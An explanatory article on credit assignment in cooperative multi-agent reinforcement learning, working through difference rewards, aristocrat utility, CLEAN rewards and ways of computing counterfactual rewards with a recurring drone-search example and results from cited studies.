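# Counterfactual and difference rewards in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, and the reassignment of rewards in deep Q-learning

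## Why is a shared reward hard to learn from?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error to earn a common score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single program (the agent) encounters a situation (the state), picks an action and receives a number (the reward). Over many repetitions, it adjusts its rule for picking actions (its policy) to increase its total reward. In the cooperative version, several agents act at once and all receive the same number (the team reward). Researchers have applied this setup to traffic signals, network routing and combat units in video games.

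The running example is three drones searching a region for missing hikers. At each step, a drone can fly to a neighbouring spot, recharge, or photograph the site below it. The team earns one point for each site it photographs for the first time. If two drones photograph the same new site at once, the team still earns only one point. Suppose that in one step drone 1 photographs a new northern site while drones 2 and 3 both photograph a new southern one. The team reward is 2, and each drone's learning program receives a reward of 2.

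The state s here includes everything that affects what happens next: the drones' positions, their batteries, and the sites already done. Each drone sees only part of this through its own observation, say a camera view and a battery reading. The joint action a lists what all three drones do in the step, and the team reward r = R(s, a) depends on both the state and the joint action. The standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it by its agents, states, actions, probabilities of moving from state to state, reward function, observations and their probabilities, time limit, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A solution is one policy per agent, and each policy may depend only on what that agent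 has done and observed.

Treating the drones as one large agent scales badly. Three drones with five actions each have 125 joint actions, which is manageable, but ten drones have almost ten million. A single controller would also need every drone's observations at every step, and radio links fail. Computing an optimal policy takes time polynomial in the problem's size when the problem is finite and fully observed, but the worst case for a Dec-POMDP is essentially doubly exponential. Practical methods therefore learn decent policies from experience, and most of the feedback they learn from is the single number r.

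### Which drone, and which move

Agogino's *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems* separates two things that a learner has to work out from a shared reward. One is structural credit assignment, which means finding how much a particular agent contributed to the common task. In the example, if drone 1 had done nothing, the team would have earned 1 instead of 2, so its photograph was worth a point. If drone 3 had done nothing, the team would still have earned 2. The difference reward is the team's actual reward minus the reward it would have earned without the agent's action. But all three programs received the same 2, so a learner that reinforces whatever preceded a high reward will reinforce drone 3's wasted photograph as strongly as drone 1's useful one.

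Temporal credit assignment means working out which actions in a sequence led to a reward. Suppose drone 1 recharges at step 1, flies at steps 2 and 3, and at step 4 photographs a distant site that it could not have reached without recharging. The point arrives at step 4, but the decision to recharge at step 1 made the photograph possible. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces this problem to Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 asked how to spread the credit for a success over the many decisions behind it. Chess is the usual example, and *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) still uses it. A win gives a reward of +1 at the end of the game, but the final move is rarely the only reason for the win.

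Credit over time and credit between agents have mostly been studied separately. The survey by Pignatelli and colleagues, for instance, explicitly leaves out credit between agents. But a team that acts over several steps faces both problems at once. *QUICR-Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* describes the usual approach, in which temporal-difference methods such as Q-learning assign credit over time and specially designed reward functions assign it between agents.

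### Q-learning and deep Q-networks

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a), the Q-value, of the discounted future reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each step of experience yields a transition (s, a, r, s′): the state, the action, the reward and the next state. From the transition the algorithm computes a TD target (TD stands for temporal difference),

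y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. It then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [y − Q(s, a)].

A drone learning with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1 photographs a new site, and the reward is 1. Its current estimate for that action is 2.0, and its best estimate in the next state is 3.0. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7. The TD error, which is the target minus the current estimate, is 1.7, so the new estimate is 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.7 = 2.17.

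The target contains the value of the next state, so credit travels backwards, but slowly. If the drone that recharges, flies twice and then photographs the distant site starts with all its estimates at zero, only the photograph has a positive value after one episode, 0.1. After the second episode, the last flight has a value of 0.009. The estimate for recharging first rises in the fourth episode, by less than a ten-thousandth, whereas its correct value is 0.9³, or about 0.73. Hundreds of repetitions would close the gap. For a single agent with a finite table of states, enough exploration and a suitably shrinking α, Q-learning provably converges to the right values.

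A table cannot hold every possible camera image, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one Q-value per action. This is the deep Q-network, or DQN. Training nudges the weights θ so as to shrink the squared TD error,

loss = (y − Q(s, a; θ))²,

averaged over a batch of transitions. In the worked example the loss is 1.7² = 2.89. If the transition ends the episode there is no next state to value, and the target is just r. On seven Atari games the method beat all earlier learning approaches on six and a human expert on three. Mnih and colleagues also changed the reward during training: they set every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1, so that one learning rate would suit all the games, and accepted that the network could then no longer distinguish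 a large gain from a small one.

Training a network on its own predictions tends to be unstable, and DQN counters this with a replay memory and a target network. The replay memory stores the agent's transitions, and each update trains on a random batch of them. Mnih and colleagues kept the latest million frames and used batches of 32 transitions. Each transition can be used in many updates, and random sampling makes the transitions in a batch less alike than consecutive frames would be. It also guards against a feedback loop in which, for example, a network that currently favours moving left is trained only on what happens there. The target network is an older copy of the weights that computes y and is updated only periodically. Without it, each update to Q would also shift the target Q was being trained towards. When an agent sees only part of the state, the usual remedy is a recurrent network,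 which carries a summary of past observations from step to step.

All of this addresses time and noise. None of it tells drone 3 that its photograph was redundant.

### When every drone learns alone

The simplest way to train the team is independent Q-learning, in which each agent runs Q-learning on its own observations and actions, uses the team reward as r, and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Amato shows that each agent then learns an average over what its teammates did during training. This would be an ordinary single-agent problem if the teammates' policies were fixed, but they change because the teammates are learning too.

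In an example without drone 1, drones 2 and 3 each choose between two new sites, north and south. The team reward is 2 if they choose different sites and 1 if both go south. Early in training, drone 2 goes north 80% of the time, so flying south brings drone 3 an average team reward of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Later, drone 2 goes south 90% of the time, and the same choice in the same state brings drone 3 an average of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, though neither drone 3 nor the sites have changed. This is the moving-target problem, or nonstationarity, and it means that Q-learning's convergence guarantee for a single agent no longer holds. The drones also have a coordination problem. Because north–south and south–north are equally good for the pair, each drone may estimate the same value for both sites, and both drones may then go north.

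The replay memory makes this problem worse because it is full of transitions from when drone 2 still went north. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) noted in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work had kept only short, recent memories or switched replay off, which reduces sample efficiency and threatens stability. They proposed two alternatives. The first weights each stored transition by how likely the teammates' actions are now, divided by how likely they were when the agent collected it. An old transition in which drone 2 flew north would get a weight of 0.1 / 0.8, or one eighth, while one in which it flew south would get 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. These ratios can become very large, which makes the updates noisy. The second method avoids the ratios and instead gives each Q-network a small extra input, a "fingerprint", that indicates when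 in training a transition was collected. In StarCraft combat tasks, both methods let the agents learn with a replay memory. Amato describes a different problem with a simpler remedy. Agents that sample separately from their own memories learn from different events, so it helps if they all draw the same episodes and time steps.

Independent Q-learning often works despite the shared reward, so a more elaborate method is only worth using if it does better. But independent learners can fail even in simple games. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier showed in 1998 that they could fail in a game with two agents, three actions each and no states, because an agent cannot distinguish a teammate's exploration from chance in the environment. Learning is harder in larger teams, because a larger share of each agent's reward has nothing to do with its own behaviour.

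### Lazy agents

A shared reward can also teach an agent to do nothing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, named this the "lazy agent" problem and explained it with a two-player football team whose reward is the number of goals. One player becomes the better scorer. The weaker player's shots lead to worse results on average, so the updates lower the value of shooting for that player, who then stops shooting and never improves. The team ends up with one active player, and the shared reward gives the learner no sign of the problem.

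Sunehag and colleagues first saw a lazy agent in a centralised learner, where one network chose both agents' actions. They also saw one with their own method, value decomposition, which trains a sum of per-agent values on the team reward. In Fetch, a grid-world task, two agents carried items through a single corridor for 3 points per pick-up and 5 per delivery, and one agent became lazy when each had a separate network. When the agents shared weights and each had a label identifying it, they learned the task perfectly. Sharing weights caused trouble in another task, where one agent's rewards were ten times the other's. Over all seven tasks, value decomposition did much better than centralised or fully independent learners.

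Those results are from 2017 on small mazes, and later evidence is mixed. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes lazy agents as a persistent problem in both classical teams and teams of language models. However, *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites work in which independent learners that share parameters and train with PPO on the team reward alone match credit-assignment methods on the same StarCraft benchmarks. Together with Fetch, this suggests that shared weights account for some of the benefit that people attribute to credit assignment, probably because every agent's experience improves the one network they all use. Credit assignment can still be useful, but any comparison with "independent learning" depends heavily on whether the independent learners shared weights.

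### Policies, critics and what training may see

PPO belongs to the policy-gradient family, which adjusts a policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values. After an episode, the algorithm raises the probability of each action it took in proportion to the return G, the discounted reward that followed. Returns are noisy, so most versions subtract a baseline, a prediction of the return from that state. If the team usually earns 11 from some state and this time earns 12, the update is proportional to 1 instead of 12. As long as the baseline does not depend on the action, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged and can greatly reduce its variance. A critic is a network that predicts future reward. It can supply the baseline or the whole estimate of an action's advantage, which is how much better the action was than usual. A theorem shows that if all agents update at the same time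 on the same episodes, each agent's separate gradient step on the team reward amounts to its part of the joint gradient step. The shared reward therefore gives the correct update direction on average, but individual updates vary widely. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor, 2018) cites a proof that the probability of a step in the correct direction falls exponentially with the number of agents.

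One response is to let the algorithm use more information during training than the agents will have afterwards. Under centralised training with decentralised execution, the learner may use the true state, every agent's actions and any available simulator during training, but each drone then flies using only its own observations. A critic can therefore score joint actions that no single drone could observe, and a training program can calculate what the reward would have been had drone 3 stayed put. This is now by far the most popular arrangement, but Amato warns against assuming that it works best. In theory, under mild assumptions, a centralised critic gives the same expected update as separate critics. In practice, the results are often similar and sometimes worse, partly because the extra inputs make the critic's function harder to learn.

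### Sample efficiency and stability

Sample efficiency is how much experience a method needs to reach a given performance, counted in steps, episodes or frames. Collecting that experience takes the most resources, whether it comes from real drones or a slow simulator. Sunehag and colleagues measured sample efficiency by the area under the learning curve over 50,000 episodes, which is larger when a method improves early, and reported final performance separately. Both measures are needed because a method that learns quickly and then stalls can have the same area as one that starts slowly and ends far higher.

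Stability is how little performance varies between runs and how rarely learning collapses or diverges. Sunehag and colleagues repeated every experiment ten times with different random seeds because results vary between runs. DQN is always at risk of diverging because it combines three properties that Hernandez-Leal and colleagues list as dangerous together: a function approximator such as a neural network, targets built from the learner's own estimates, and training on data from a policy other than the one being learned. A change to the reward can improve sample efficiency but make learning less stable. For example, a method that needs half the episodes but fails in two runs out of ten may still have the better average learning curve.

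## What is a difference reward, and when does it help the team?

Instead of the shared team reward, each agent can learn from its own difference reward:

D_i = R(s, a) − R(s, (a_-i, c_i)).

Here a_-i denotes the actions of every agent except i, and c_i is the default action, often "do nothing", that replaces agent i's own. Both terms use the same state and the same teammates' actions.

Suppose the three drones face three new sites worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and each site still pays only once. Drones 1 and 2 both photograph the 10-point site and drone 3 photographs the 6-point site, so the team earns 16. If drone 1 had done nothing, drone 2 would still have collected the 10 points, so D_1 = 16 − 16 = 0. By the same reasoning, D_2 = 0. Without drone 3 the team would have earned 10, so D_3 = 6. If drone 1 photographs the 4-point site instead, the team earns 20, compared with 16 without drone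 1, so D_1 = 4. Both the team reward and D_1 rise by 4. D_2 also rises, from 0 to 10, even though drone 2 did nothing new, because it is now the only drone at the 10-point site.

The idea goes back to David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer at NASA's Ames Research Center. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), they asked how to set the goals of many learning programs so that the system as a whole does well, without modelling the system in detail. To score an agent, they took the full record of events, set ("clamped") the part the agent had influenced to a fixed value, and subtracted the altered record's score from the actual score. They named the result the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. When the fixed value is zero and there is only one step, it is the difference reward with "do nothing" as the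 default. In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2002), they used it to train network routers. In their simulations, cost per packet was up to 32% higher when each router instead picked the lowest-cost path for its own traffic. More recently, *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the method to train a team of drones, with the drone's absence as the counterfactual.

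### Why raising D_i raises the team reward

Let agent i switch from action x to action y while the state and its teammates' actions stay the same. The change in its difference reward is

D_i(y) − D_i(x) = [R(s, (a_-i, y)) − R(s, (a_-i, c_i))] − [R(s, (a_-i, x)) − R(s, (a_-i, c_i))]
= R(s, (a_-i, y)) − R(s, (a_-i, x)).

The subtracted term does not depend on agent i's action, so when agent i alone changes its action, D_i changes by the same amount as the team reward. D_i therefore rises if and only if the team reward rises, a property Wolpert and Tumer call "factored". This holds for any default action, and for any other subtracted term that does not depend on what agent i did.

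Many plausible ways of dividing a reward lack this property. Suppose the drones at a site split its points equally. In the opening position the shares are 5, 5 and 6, which add up to the team's 16. But drone 1 would get only 4 points at the empty site, so it does better by staying, and the team never reaches 20.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, found the same failure on a larger scale. In their simulation, 168 agents each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors added x·e^(−x/6) to the team reward, which is highest at six visitors. When each night's visitors split that night's reward, the agents spread evenly, about 24 to a night, and the team earned 3.25 a week. With difference rewards, six agents went on each of six nights and the other 132 went on the seventh, which earned the team 13.05,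 close to the best possible. The results differ because equal shares would draw agents out of the crowd and difference rewards would not. An agent that moved from the crowd to a night with six visitors would get an equal share of about 0.31, far more than it gets in the crowd. But the move would lower that night's total from 2.21 to 2.18, so its difference reward there would be about −0.03.

Difference rewards, unlike equal shares, need not add up to the team reward. In the drones' opening position they total 6, while the team reward is 16. They can also total more than the team reward. In an example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), three agents get 6, 6 and 3 when the team earned 14. The paper treats this as a problem when an algorithm learns directly from the credits, and contrasts difference rewards with Shapley values, which always add up to the team reward. An agent's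 Shapley value is its contribution averaged over every order in which the team could have been assembled. But adding up does not guarantee good incentives. In the drones' opening position, the Shapley values are 5, 5 and 6, the same as the equal shares, and they too would keep drone 1 where it is.

### Signal and noise

The team reward passes the alignment test trivially because it is aligned with itself. But it is a noisy signal, so in the bar simulation, teams trained on it had reached only 6.01 by the time teams trained on difference rewards had reached 13.05.

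In the simplest case, the team reward is a sum of N independent contributions, one per agent, each with variance σ². The team reward then has variance Nσ², of which agent i causes σ², a share of 1/N. In a team of 100, the other agents cause 99% of the variance in the reward that each agent learns from. An agent can average out this noise by trying each action many times, but the number of trials it needs grows roughly in proportion to N. The difference reward removes the noise because the other agents' contributions appear in both of its terms and cancel. This leaves agent i's contribution minus a constant, which has variance σ², all of it caused by agent i.

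Wolpert and Tumer measured the effect with a ratio they called learnability, which is how strongly a score responds to the agent's own behaviour divided by how strongly it responds to everyone else's. In the bar simulation, the ratio was about 11 times higher for the difference reward than for the team reward. Training on the team reward took 6,500 weeks to converge, more than 30 times as long as training on difference rewards. In a version where only one night counted, training on the team reward took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as training on difference rewards. These are averages over 50 runs of a very simple learner in a problem with no states, so they are more useful for illustrating the argument than for predicting the gain in a modern system.

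Any algorithm that learns only from the shared reward can face this dependence on team size, as Bagnell and Ng (2005) proved in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. In their construction, each of n agents has two actions, one right and one wrong, and the reward is the fraction of agents that chose correctly. One trial can return only n + 1 different rewards, so m trials can lead a learner to at most (n + 1)^m different conclusions. There are 2^n possible sets of right answers, so m has to grow almost in proportion to n. For 100,000 traffic lights, with one trial a day, their formula gives a minimum of about 2,800 days. If each agent's own reward is visible and each agent affects only a few neighbours, the number of trials needs to grow only with the logarithm of n. A difference reward can get around the lower bound, but something has to supply the extra information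 it uses, which is what the team would have earned under an action that nobody took.

The cancellation is also complete only when contributions add. Wolpert and Tumer showed that a score cannot in general be both perfectly aligned and free of noise from teammates. In their example, the team reward is the product of two agents' numbers. The first agent should raise its number if the second agent's is positive and lower it if the second agent's is negative, so no score that ignores the second agent can be aligned. Similarly, drone 1's reward for photographing the 10-point site is 10 or 0 depending on what drone 2 does.

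### Choosing the default action

Every default action gives an aligned reward, but some give a much noisier one. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, looked for the subtracted term that leaves the least noise and arrived, under some approximations, at an average over the agent's own policy:

AU_i = R(s, a) − Σ_b π_i(b | s) R(s, (a_-i, b)),

where π_i(b | s) is the probability that agent i picks action b in state s. They called this the aristocrat utility, because it compares the agent's action with its average action. The subtracted sum is the counterfactual baseline, the expected outcome if the agent redrew its action from its own policy while its teammates' actions stayed fixed.

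A two-drone example shows how much the choice matters. Drone 2 goes to the 10-point site or the 6-point site with equal probability. Drone 1 chooses between the 10-point site and the 4-point site, and currently picks each half the time. In each cell below, the number before "or" applies when drone 2 is at the 10-point site, and the number after it applies when drone 2 is at the 6-point site.

| What drone 1 learns from | Drone 1 at the 10-point site | Drone 1 at the 4-point site | Sum of the two variances |
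|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 10 or 16 | 14 or 10 | 13 |
| D_1, default "do nothing" | 0 or 10 | 4 or 4 | 25 |
| D_1, default "10-point site" | 0 or 0 | 4 or −6 | 25 |
| Aristocrat utility | −2 or 3 | 2 or −3 | 12.5 |

In every row the 10-point site is better by 1 point on average, as alignment requires. The noise around that gap differs by a factor of two, and with only two drones the ordinary difference reward is noisier than the team reward. If we add eight more drones, each earning 0 or 10 points at random somewhere else, the variance for the team reward rises from 13 to 413, while the other three rows don't change. A difference reward therefore helps most in large teams where most agents have little effect on one another, and it may not help at all in a team of two.

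The aristocrat utility is difficult to use in practice because computing it requires the agent's current action probabilities, which change as the agent learns from it. Wolpert and Tumer called this a self-consistency problem and avoided it by using an ordinary difference reward whose default was the average action. In the bar problem, that default is one seventh of a visit on every night, which no agent could choose but which can still be used in the reward formula. When each agent picked a single night, agents reached the optimum quickly with this default and did quite well with "stay at home". They did poorly with "attend every night", although it was just as aligned. It caught up only when agents had to attend six nights out of seven, which made it nearly the same as the average.

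Averaging the rewards works for any short list of actions, including those of drones that photograph sites, for which an average action has no obvious meaning. Averaging the rewards also suits policy-gradient methods. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* that the subtracted average does not depend on the action the agent took, so within a single step it works like any other baseline.

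Averaging is harder when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, because there are infinitely many of them. Huang (2026), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, notes that choosing a default by hand takes detailed knowledge of the task and has to be redone for each new one. Huang's method instead draws the default at random from the agent's own replay memory, so the default follows the agent's behaviour as it changes during training. In simulated driving with two to seven controlled vehicles, the method outperformed several established ones. A single random draw worked better than an average of several, the opposite of what we would expect from the noise argument. But the two results do not directly conflict, because Huang subtracts a critic's estimates rather than true rewards, and a critic can be badly wrong about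 actions that are rare in its training data.

### One step, one agent at a time

The alignment proof assumes that teammates' actions stay fixed, but they change during training. In the drones' opening position, drones 1 and 2 are both at the 10-point site with difference rewards of 0. Either could raise its difference reward to 4, and help the team, by moving alone to the 4-point site. But if both move there, nobody photographs the 10-point site and the team reward falls from 16 to 10. Low learning rates and some randomness in the choice of actions make such simultaneous moves less likely, but the difference reward does not rule them out.

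For the same reason, alignment guarantees only a local optimum. If no agent can raise its own difference reward, then no agent can raise the team reward by changing alone, but two agents changing together still might. For example, if the team is rewarded for a site only when two drones photograph it at once, neither drone has a reason to go there alone.

The proof also covers only the current step's reward. A drone that spends its battery on the 4-point site changes what the team can do afterwards, and the formula for D_i leaves that out. Wolpert and Tumer's original version handled time by clamping everything that the agent's action went on to affect, in all later steps and for all agents. The alignment theorem then holds for whole histories, but applying it requires working out what the action affected, which they could only approximate in the routing experiments. The aristocrat utility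 subtracts the agent's own average, so its expected value is zero in every later state, good or bad. On average, then, a drone that flies to a part of the map full of valuable sites gets no credit for getting there.

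## How is the missing outcome simulated or predicted?

The environment supplies the team reward R(s, a), but not the second term of a difference reward, R(s, (a_-i, c_i)), because agent i did not take the default action c_i. The training program has to produce this value for every agent at every step. It can calculate the value from a known formula for the team's score, rerun a simulator, or train a model to predict rewards. The amount of computation depends on the number of agents, N. If the program averages over an agent's own policy instead of using a single default, it also depends on the number of actions per agent, K.

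| Source of the missing reward | What it requires | Extra work per step, single default | Extra work per step, policy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known formula | The formula, the state and everyone's actions | N calculations | N(K − 1) calculations |
| Simulator | A simulator that can return to the same state | N simulated steps | N(K − 1) simulated steps |
| Learned reward model | Many observed rewards to train on | N network evaluations | NK network evaluations |

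For ten drones with five actions each, the policy average takes 40 calculations or simulated steps, or 50 network evaluations. These are far fewer than the about ten million joint actions because each counterfactual changes only one drone's action.

The drones' formula adds up the values of the new sites that at least one drone photographs. To find D_1, the program deletes drone 1's photograph and adds up the values again. This takes almost no computation, but the program needs a record of what every drone did.

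### Running the simulator again

Sometimes a formula can give the reward only after a simulator has produced its inputs. In *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, Tumer and Agogino (2007) trained agents on FACET, a NASA simulator of US air traffic. Each agent controlled one location on the flight paths and set how many miles apart approaching aircraft had to stay. The team's score combined penalties for late aircraft and for sectors that held more aircraft than their official capacity. Calculating these penalties from the number of aircraft in each sector took microseconds, but getting those counts took a simulator run lasting seconds. Exact difference rewards for 20 agents required 21 runs per episode, the actual run plus one for each agent.

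Tumer and Agogino therefore also tried estimating the counts. Each agent kept a table of the average aircraft counts that had followed each of its choices. To estimate the count under the default, it took the actual count, subtracted the average for its actual choice and added the average for the default. Suppose a sector with a capacity of 10 holds 12 aircraft, and the past averages are 13 for the agent's actual choice and 16 for the default. The estimated count is 12 − 13 + 16 = 15. Their congestion penalty, 50·e^(0.3 × excess), is 91 for 12 aircraft and 224 for 15, so the agent gets a credit of 133 before any weighting against delay. The estimate assumes that the agents' effects on the counts are additive, which was roughly true here because each aircraft typically came under the control of only one agent.

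In a test with 20 agents and two congested areas, every method got 2,100 simulator runs. The scores were negative, so closer to zero is better. Agents that learned from the team reward reached −412.6, and agents with exact difference rewards reached −277.0. Two versions of the estimate reached −234.4 and −232.5. The exact method did worse than the estimates because 2,100 runs gave it only 100 episodes, while the other methods got 2,100. With 44,100 runs it reached −219.9, about 5% better than the best estimate but with 21 times as many runs. Early in learning, the estimates were no better than the team reward because the averages they used came from few samples. All scores are averages over 30 trials. Each decision in the test had an immediate reward, so the results don't show how the estimates would handle long sequences of actions.

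### Common random numbers

Many simulators include chance, so a second run can differ from the first even if the agent's action had no effect. Suppose drone 1 photographs the 4-point site while drones 2 and 3 photograph the 10-point and 6-point sites, and clouds spoil each photograph with probability 0.2. Drone 1 contributes 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 points on average. If the program draws new clouds for the run without drone 1, drone 2's photograph may succeed in the actual run and fail in the other, and drone 1 then gets 10 points of credit for its teammate's luck. The difference reward D_1 is meant to reduce noise, but its variance here is 46.08, almost twice the team reward's variance of 24.32.

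The remedy is a standard simulation technique, common random numbers: both runs use the same random draws. A cloud that spoils drone 2's photograph in one run then spoils it in the other, so the teammates' results cancel. D_1 is now 4 or 0, with a variance of 2.56, one eighteenth of the previous figure. In general,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y),

and sharing the draws makes the two outcomes X and Y move together, which raises the covariance and lowers the variance of the difference.

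Starting both runs from the same random seed does not always give them the same random conditions. If the simulator takes its random numbers from a single sequence and an idle drone uses none, every later draw moves up one place, and drone 2 gets the cloud meant for drone 1. Programmers avoid this by giving each drone its own sequence. Real flights can't be repeated under the same clouds, so a program can instead compute both terms in a simulator or use a model of the average reward.

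### Teammates who explore

Common random numbers remove chance in the environment but leave the randomness in teammates' behaviour. Learning agents sometimes take random actions to find out what those actions do, and a difference reward holds teammates' actions fixed at whatever they were, random ones included. HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *CLEANing the Reward*, named this problem exploratory action noise. They studied it in a game called the Gaussian Squeeze, where each agent picks a number and the team's reward depends on the total x:

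R = x · e^(−(x − μ)² / σ²).

*Counterfactual Exploration for Improving Multiagent Learning* (Colby, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2015) used a version with 1,000 agents, μ = 200 and σ = 400, where the reward peaks at about 311 when the total is 400. If agents choose from 0 to 14 and explore 10% of the time, about 100 of them are acting at random, and they add about 700 to the total. The other 900 then do best by choosing 0, which gives a reward of about 147. If agents learn to do this, both the total and the reward fall to 0 when exploration stops. HolmesParker and colleagues saw performance fall when agents stopped exploring. Colby and colleagues found that agents trained with 10% exploration performed best when about 10% of the team was still acting at random.

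HolmesParker and colleagues' solution, CLEAN rewards (Coordinated Learning without Exploratory Action Noise), moves exploration into the calculation. Every agent takes the action it currently rates best. The program then picks an alternative action a′_i for each agent and calculates

C_i = R(s, (a_-i, a′_i)) − R(s, a).

The agent uses C_i to update its value for a′_i, an action it did not take. Suppose drones 1 and 2 are both at the 10-point site and drone 3 is at the 6-point site, so the team earns 16. If the program tests the 4-point site for drone 1, C_1 = 20 − 16 = 4, and drone 1 learns that the move is worthwhile without any drone having acted at random. This requires one counterfactual per agent per step, the same as an ordinary difference reward. In the Gaussian Squeeze with 1,000 agents and μ = σ = 175, CLEAN rewards came close to the best possible score and scored about five times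 as high as difference rewards.

But if the program tests the 4-point site for drone 2 in the same step, drone 2 also gets a credit of 4. Both drones may then move, and the team reward falls to 10. Colby and colleagues saw signs of this problem in large teams. They had each agent learn to estimate its reward from its own actions and the team reward, and in some settings these estimates outperformed exact CLEAN rewards. They attribute this to agents with different estimates switching actions at different times.

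The estimates did not always help. With 15 actions per agent, they performed 94% as well as exact CLEAN rewards and clearly beat difference rewards. With 10 actions, they performed only 78% as well as difference rewards. This may be because exploration with 10 actions adds about 450 to the total, close to the ideal 400, so there was little exploration noise to remove.

### Estimates from an agent's own records

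An agent can also estimate its difference reward without a formula, a simulator or any knowledge of its teammates' actions. In the method that Colby, Curran and Tumer (2015) describe in *Approximating Difference Evaluations with Local Information*, each agent keeps a running average of the team reward for each of its own actions:

R̂_i(a_i) ← (1 − α) R̂_i(a_i) + α r.

Its estimated difference reward is D̂_i = r − R̂_i(c_i). Computing it takes one table lookup per agent, and the agents share only the team reward. The test was a bar problem with 1,000 agents and ten nights, over 100 runs of 500,000 steps. Agents trained on the estimate took much longer to learn than those trained on the exact difference reward but ended at nearly the same performance, almost ten times that of agents trained on the team reward.

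In a problem with no states, R̂_i(c_i) is a single, slowly changing number. Subtracting it moves the agent's rewards towards zero but leaves all the noise from teammates in r, so that gain cannot come from the cancellation that makes exact difference rewards work. It may come from exploration. If an agent's values start at zero and every reward is positive, the first action it tries gets a higher value than all the others, and the agent tends to stay with it. Rewards centred on zero would make it more likely to switch.

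Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016), in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, moved to a harder problem, in which simulated rovers spread out to observe points of interest. The agents now made their estimates with neural networks, and an evolutionary algorithm chose among candidate policies. With 10 rovers, the estimated reward reached 88% of the exact difference reward's performance and beat the team reward by 23%. With 100 rovers, it fell to 79% of the exact reward's performance, but its lead over the team reward grew to 49%.

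Colby and colleagues note that the estimate no longer guarantees alignment. They checked a million random states and found that the learned estimate had the same sign as the change in the team's score after a random move in 94% of states with 10 rovers and 78% with 100. Subtracting a term that doesn't depend on the agent's action should not affect alignment, but here each candidate policy had its own network, so an error in one network could change how that candidate ranked against the others. King, Forer and colleagues (2018) later added a little communication between neighbours in *Surrogate Difference Evaluations with Limited Peer to Peer Communications*, and report 95% performance with 0.04% of the communication volume.

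### Learning the reward function

Castellini and colleagues drop the restriction to local information during training. Their first algorithm, Dr.Reinforce, assumes that the reward function is known. It is a version of REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. Each agent's difference reward ΔR_i,t is its aristocrat utility at step t, and a discounted sum of these replaces the team's return:

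ΔG_i,t = ΔR_i,t + γ ΔR_i,t+1 + γ² ΔR_i,t+2 + …

The update to agent i's policy weights is then

θ_i ← θ_i + α Σ_t γ^t ΔG_i,t ∇ log π_i(a_i,t | s_t),

where the gradient ∇ log π_i points in the direction that makes the action more likely.

Dr.ReinforceR, the second algorithm, is for problems where the reward function is unknown. It trains a network R_ψ to predict the team reward from the state and the joint action by shrinking

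loss = ½ (r − R_ψ(s, a))².

The network then supplies the baseline, while the observed reward r remains the first term:

ΔR_i = r − Σ_b π_i(b | s) R_ψ(s, (a_-i, b)).

For eight agents with five actions each, this takes 40 network evaluations per step, even though there are 390,625 possible joint actions. The network is used only during training, so each agent can still act on its own observations afterwards.

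A network that predicts rewards must cover as many joint actions as a critic that predicts Q-values, such as the one in COMA, a policy-gradient method that uses Q-values to compare an agent's action with its alternatives. But rewards are easier to learn. The reward for a given state and joint action stays the same throughout training, so learning it is ordinary regression on observed data. A Q-value depends on all later rewards, and therefore on policies that are still changing, and the critic's training target includes its own predictions.

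The number of evaluations stays low only while the counterfactual changes just one agent's action. *Multi-Agent Communication using Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Vanneste, Vanneste et al., 2023) extends the method to agents that learn to send messages. A message affects the reward through what teammates do after receiving it, so an exact calculation has to cover every combination of their actions. For three agents with five actions and four possible messages, this takes 4 × 125 = 500 evaluations for one agent's message. Vanneste and colleagues instead vary one agent's actions at a time and sample the others', which takes 4 × 15 = 60.

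### Two gridworlds

Castellini and colleagues tested both algorithms on a 10 × 10 grid with teams of three, five and eight agents that could move in four directions or stand still. In the multi-rover task, the agents had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks. The reward depended on the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent, with a penalty for collisions. In the predator–prey task, the team earned a bonus whenever a randomly moving prey was within one cell of a predator. They compared the algorithms with independent REINFORCE on the team reward, a centralised critic without counterfactuals, COMA, and the local estimate described above, adapted to policy gradients. The published article reports medians over 30 runs, although its appendix gives the number as 10.

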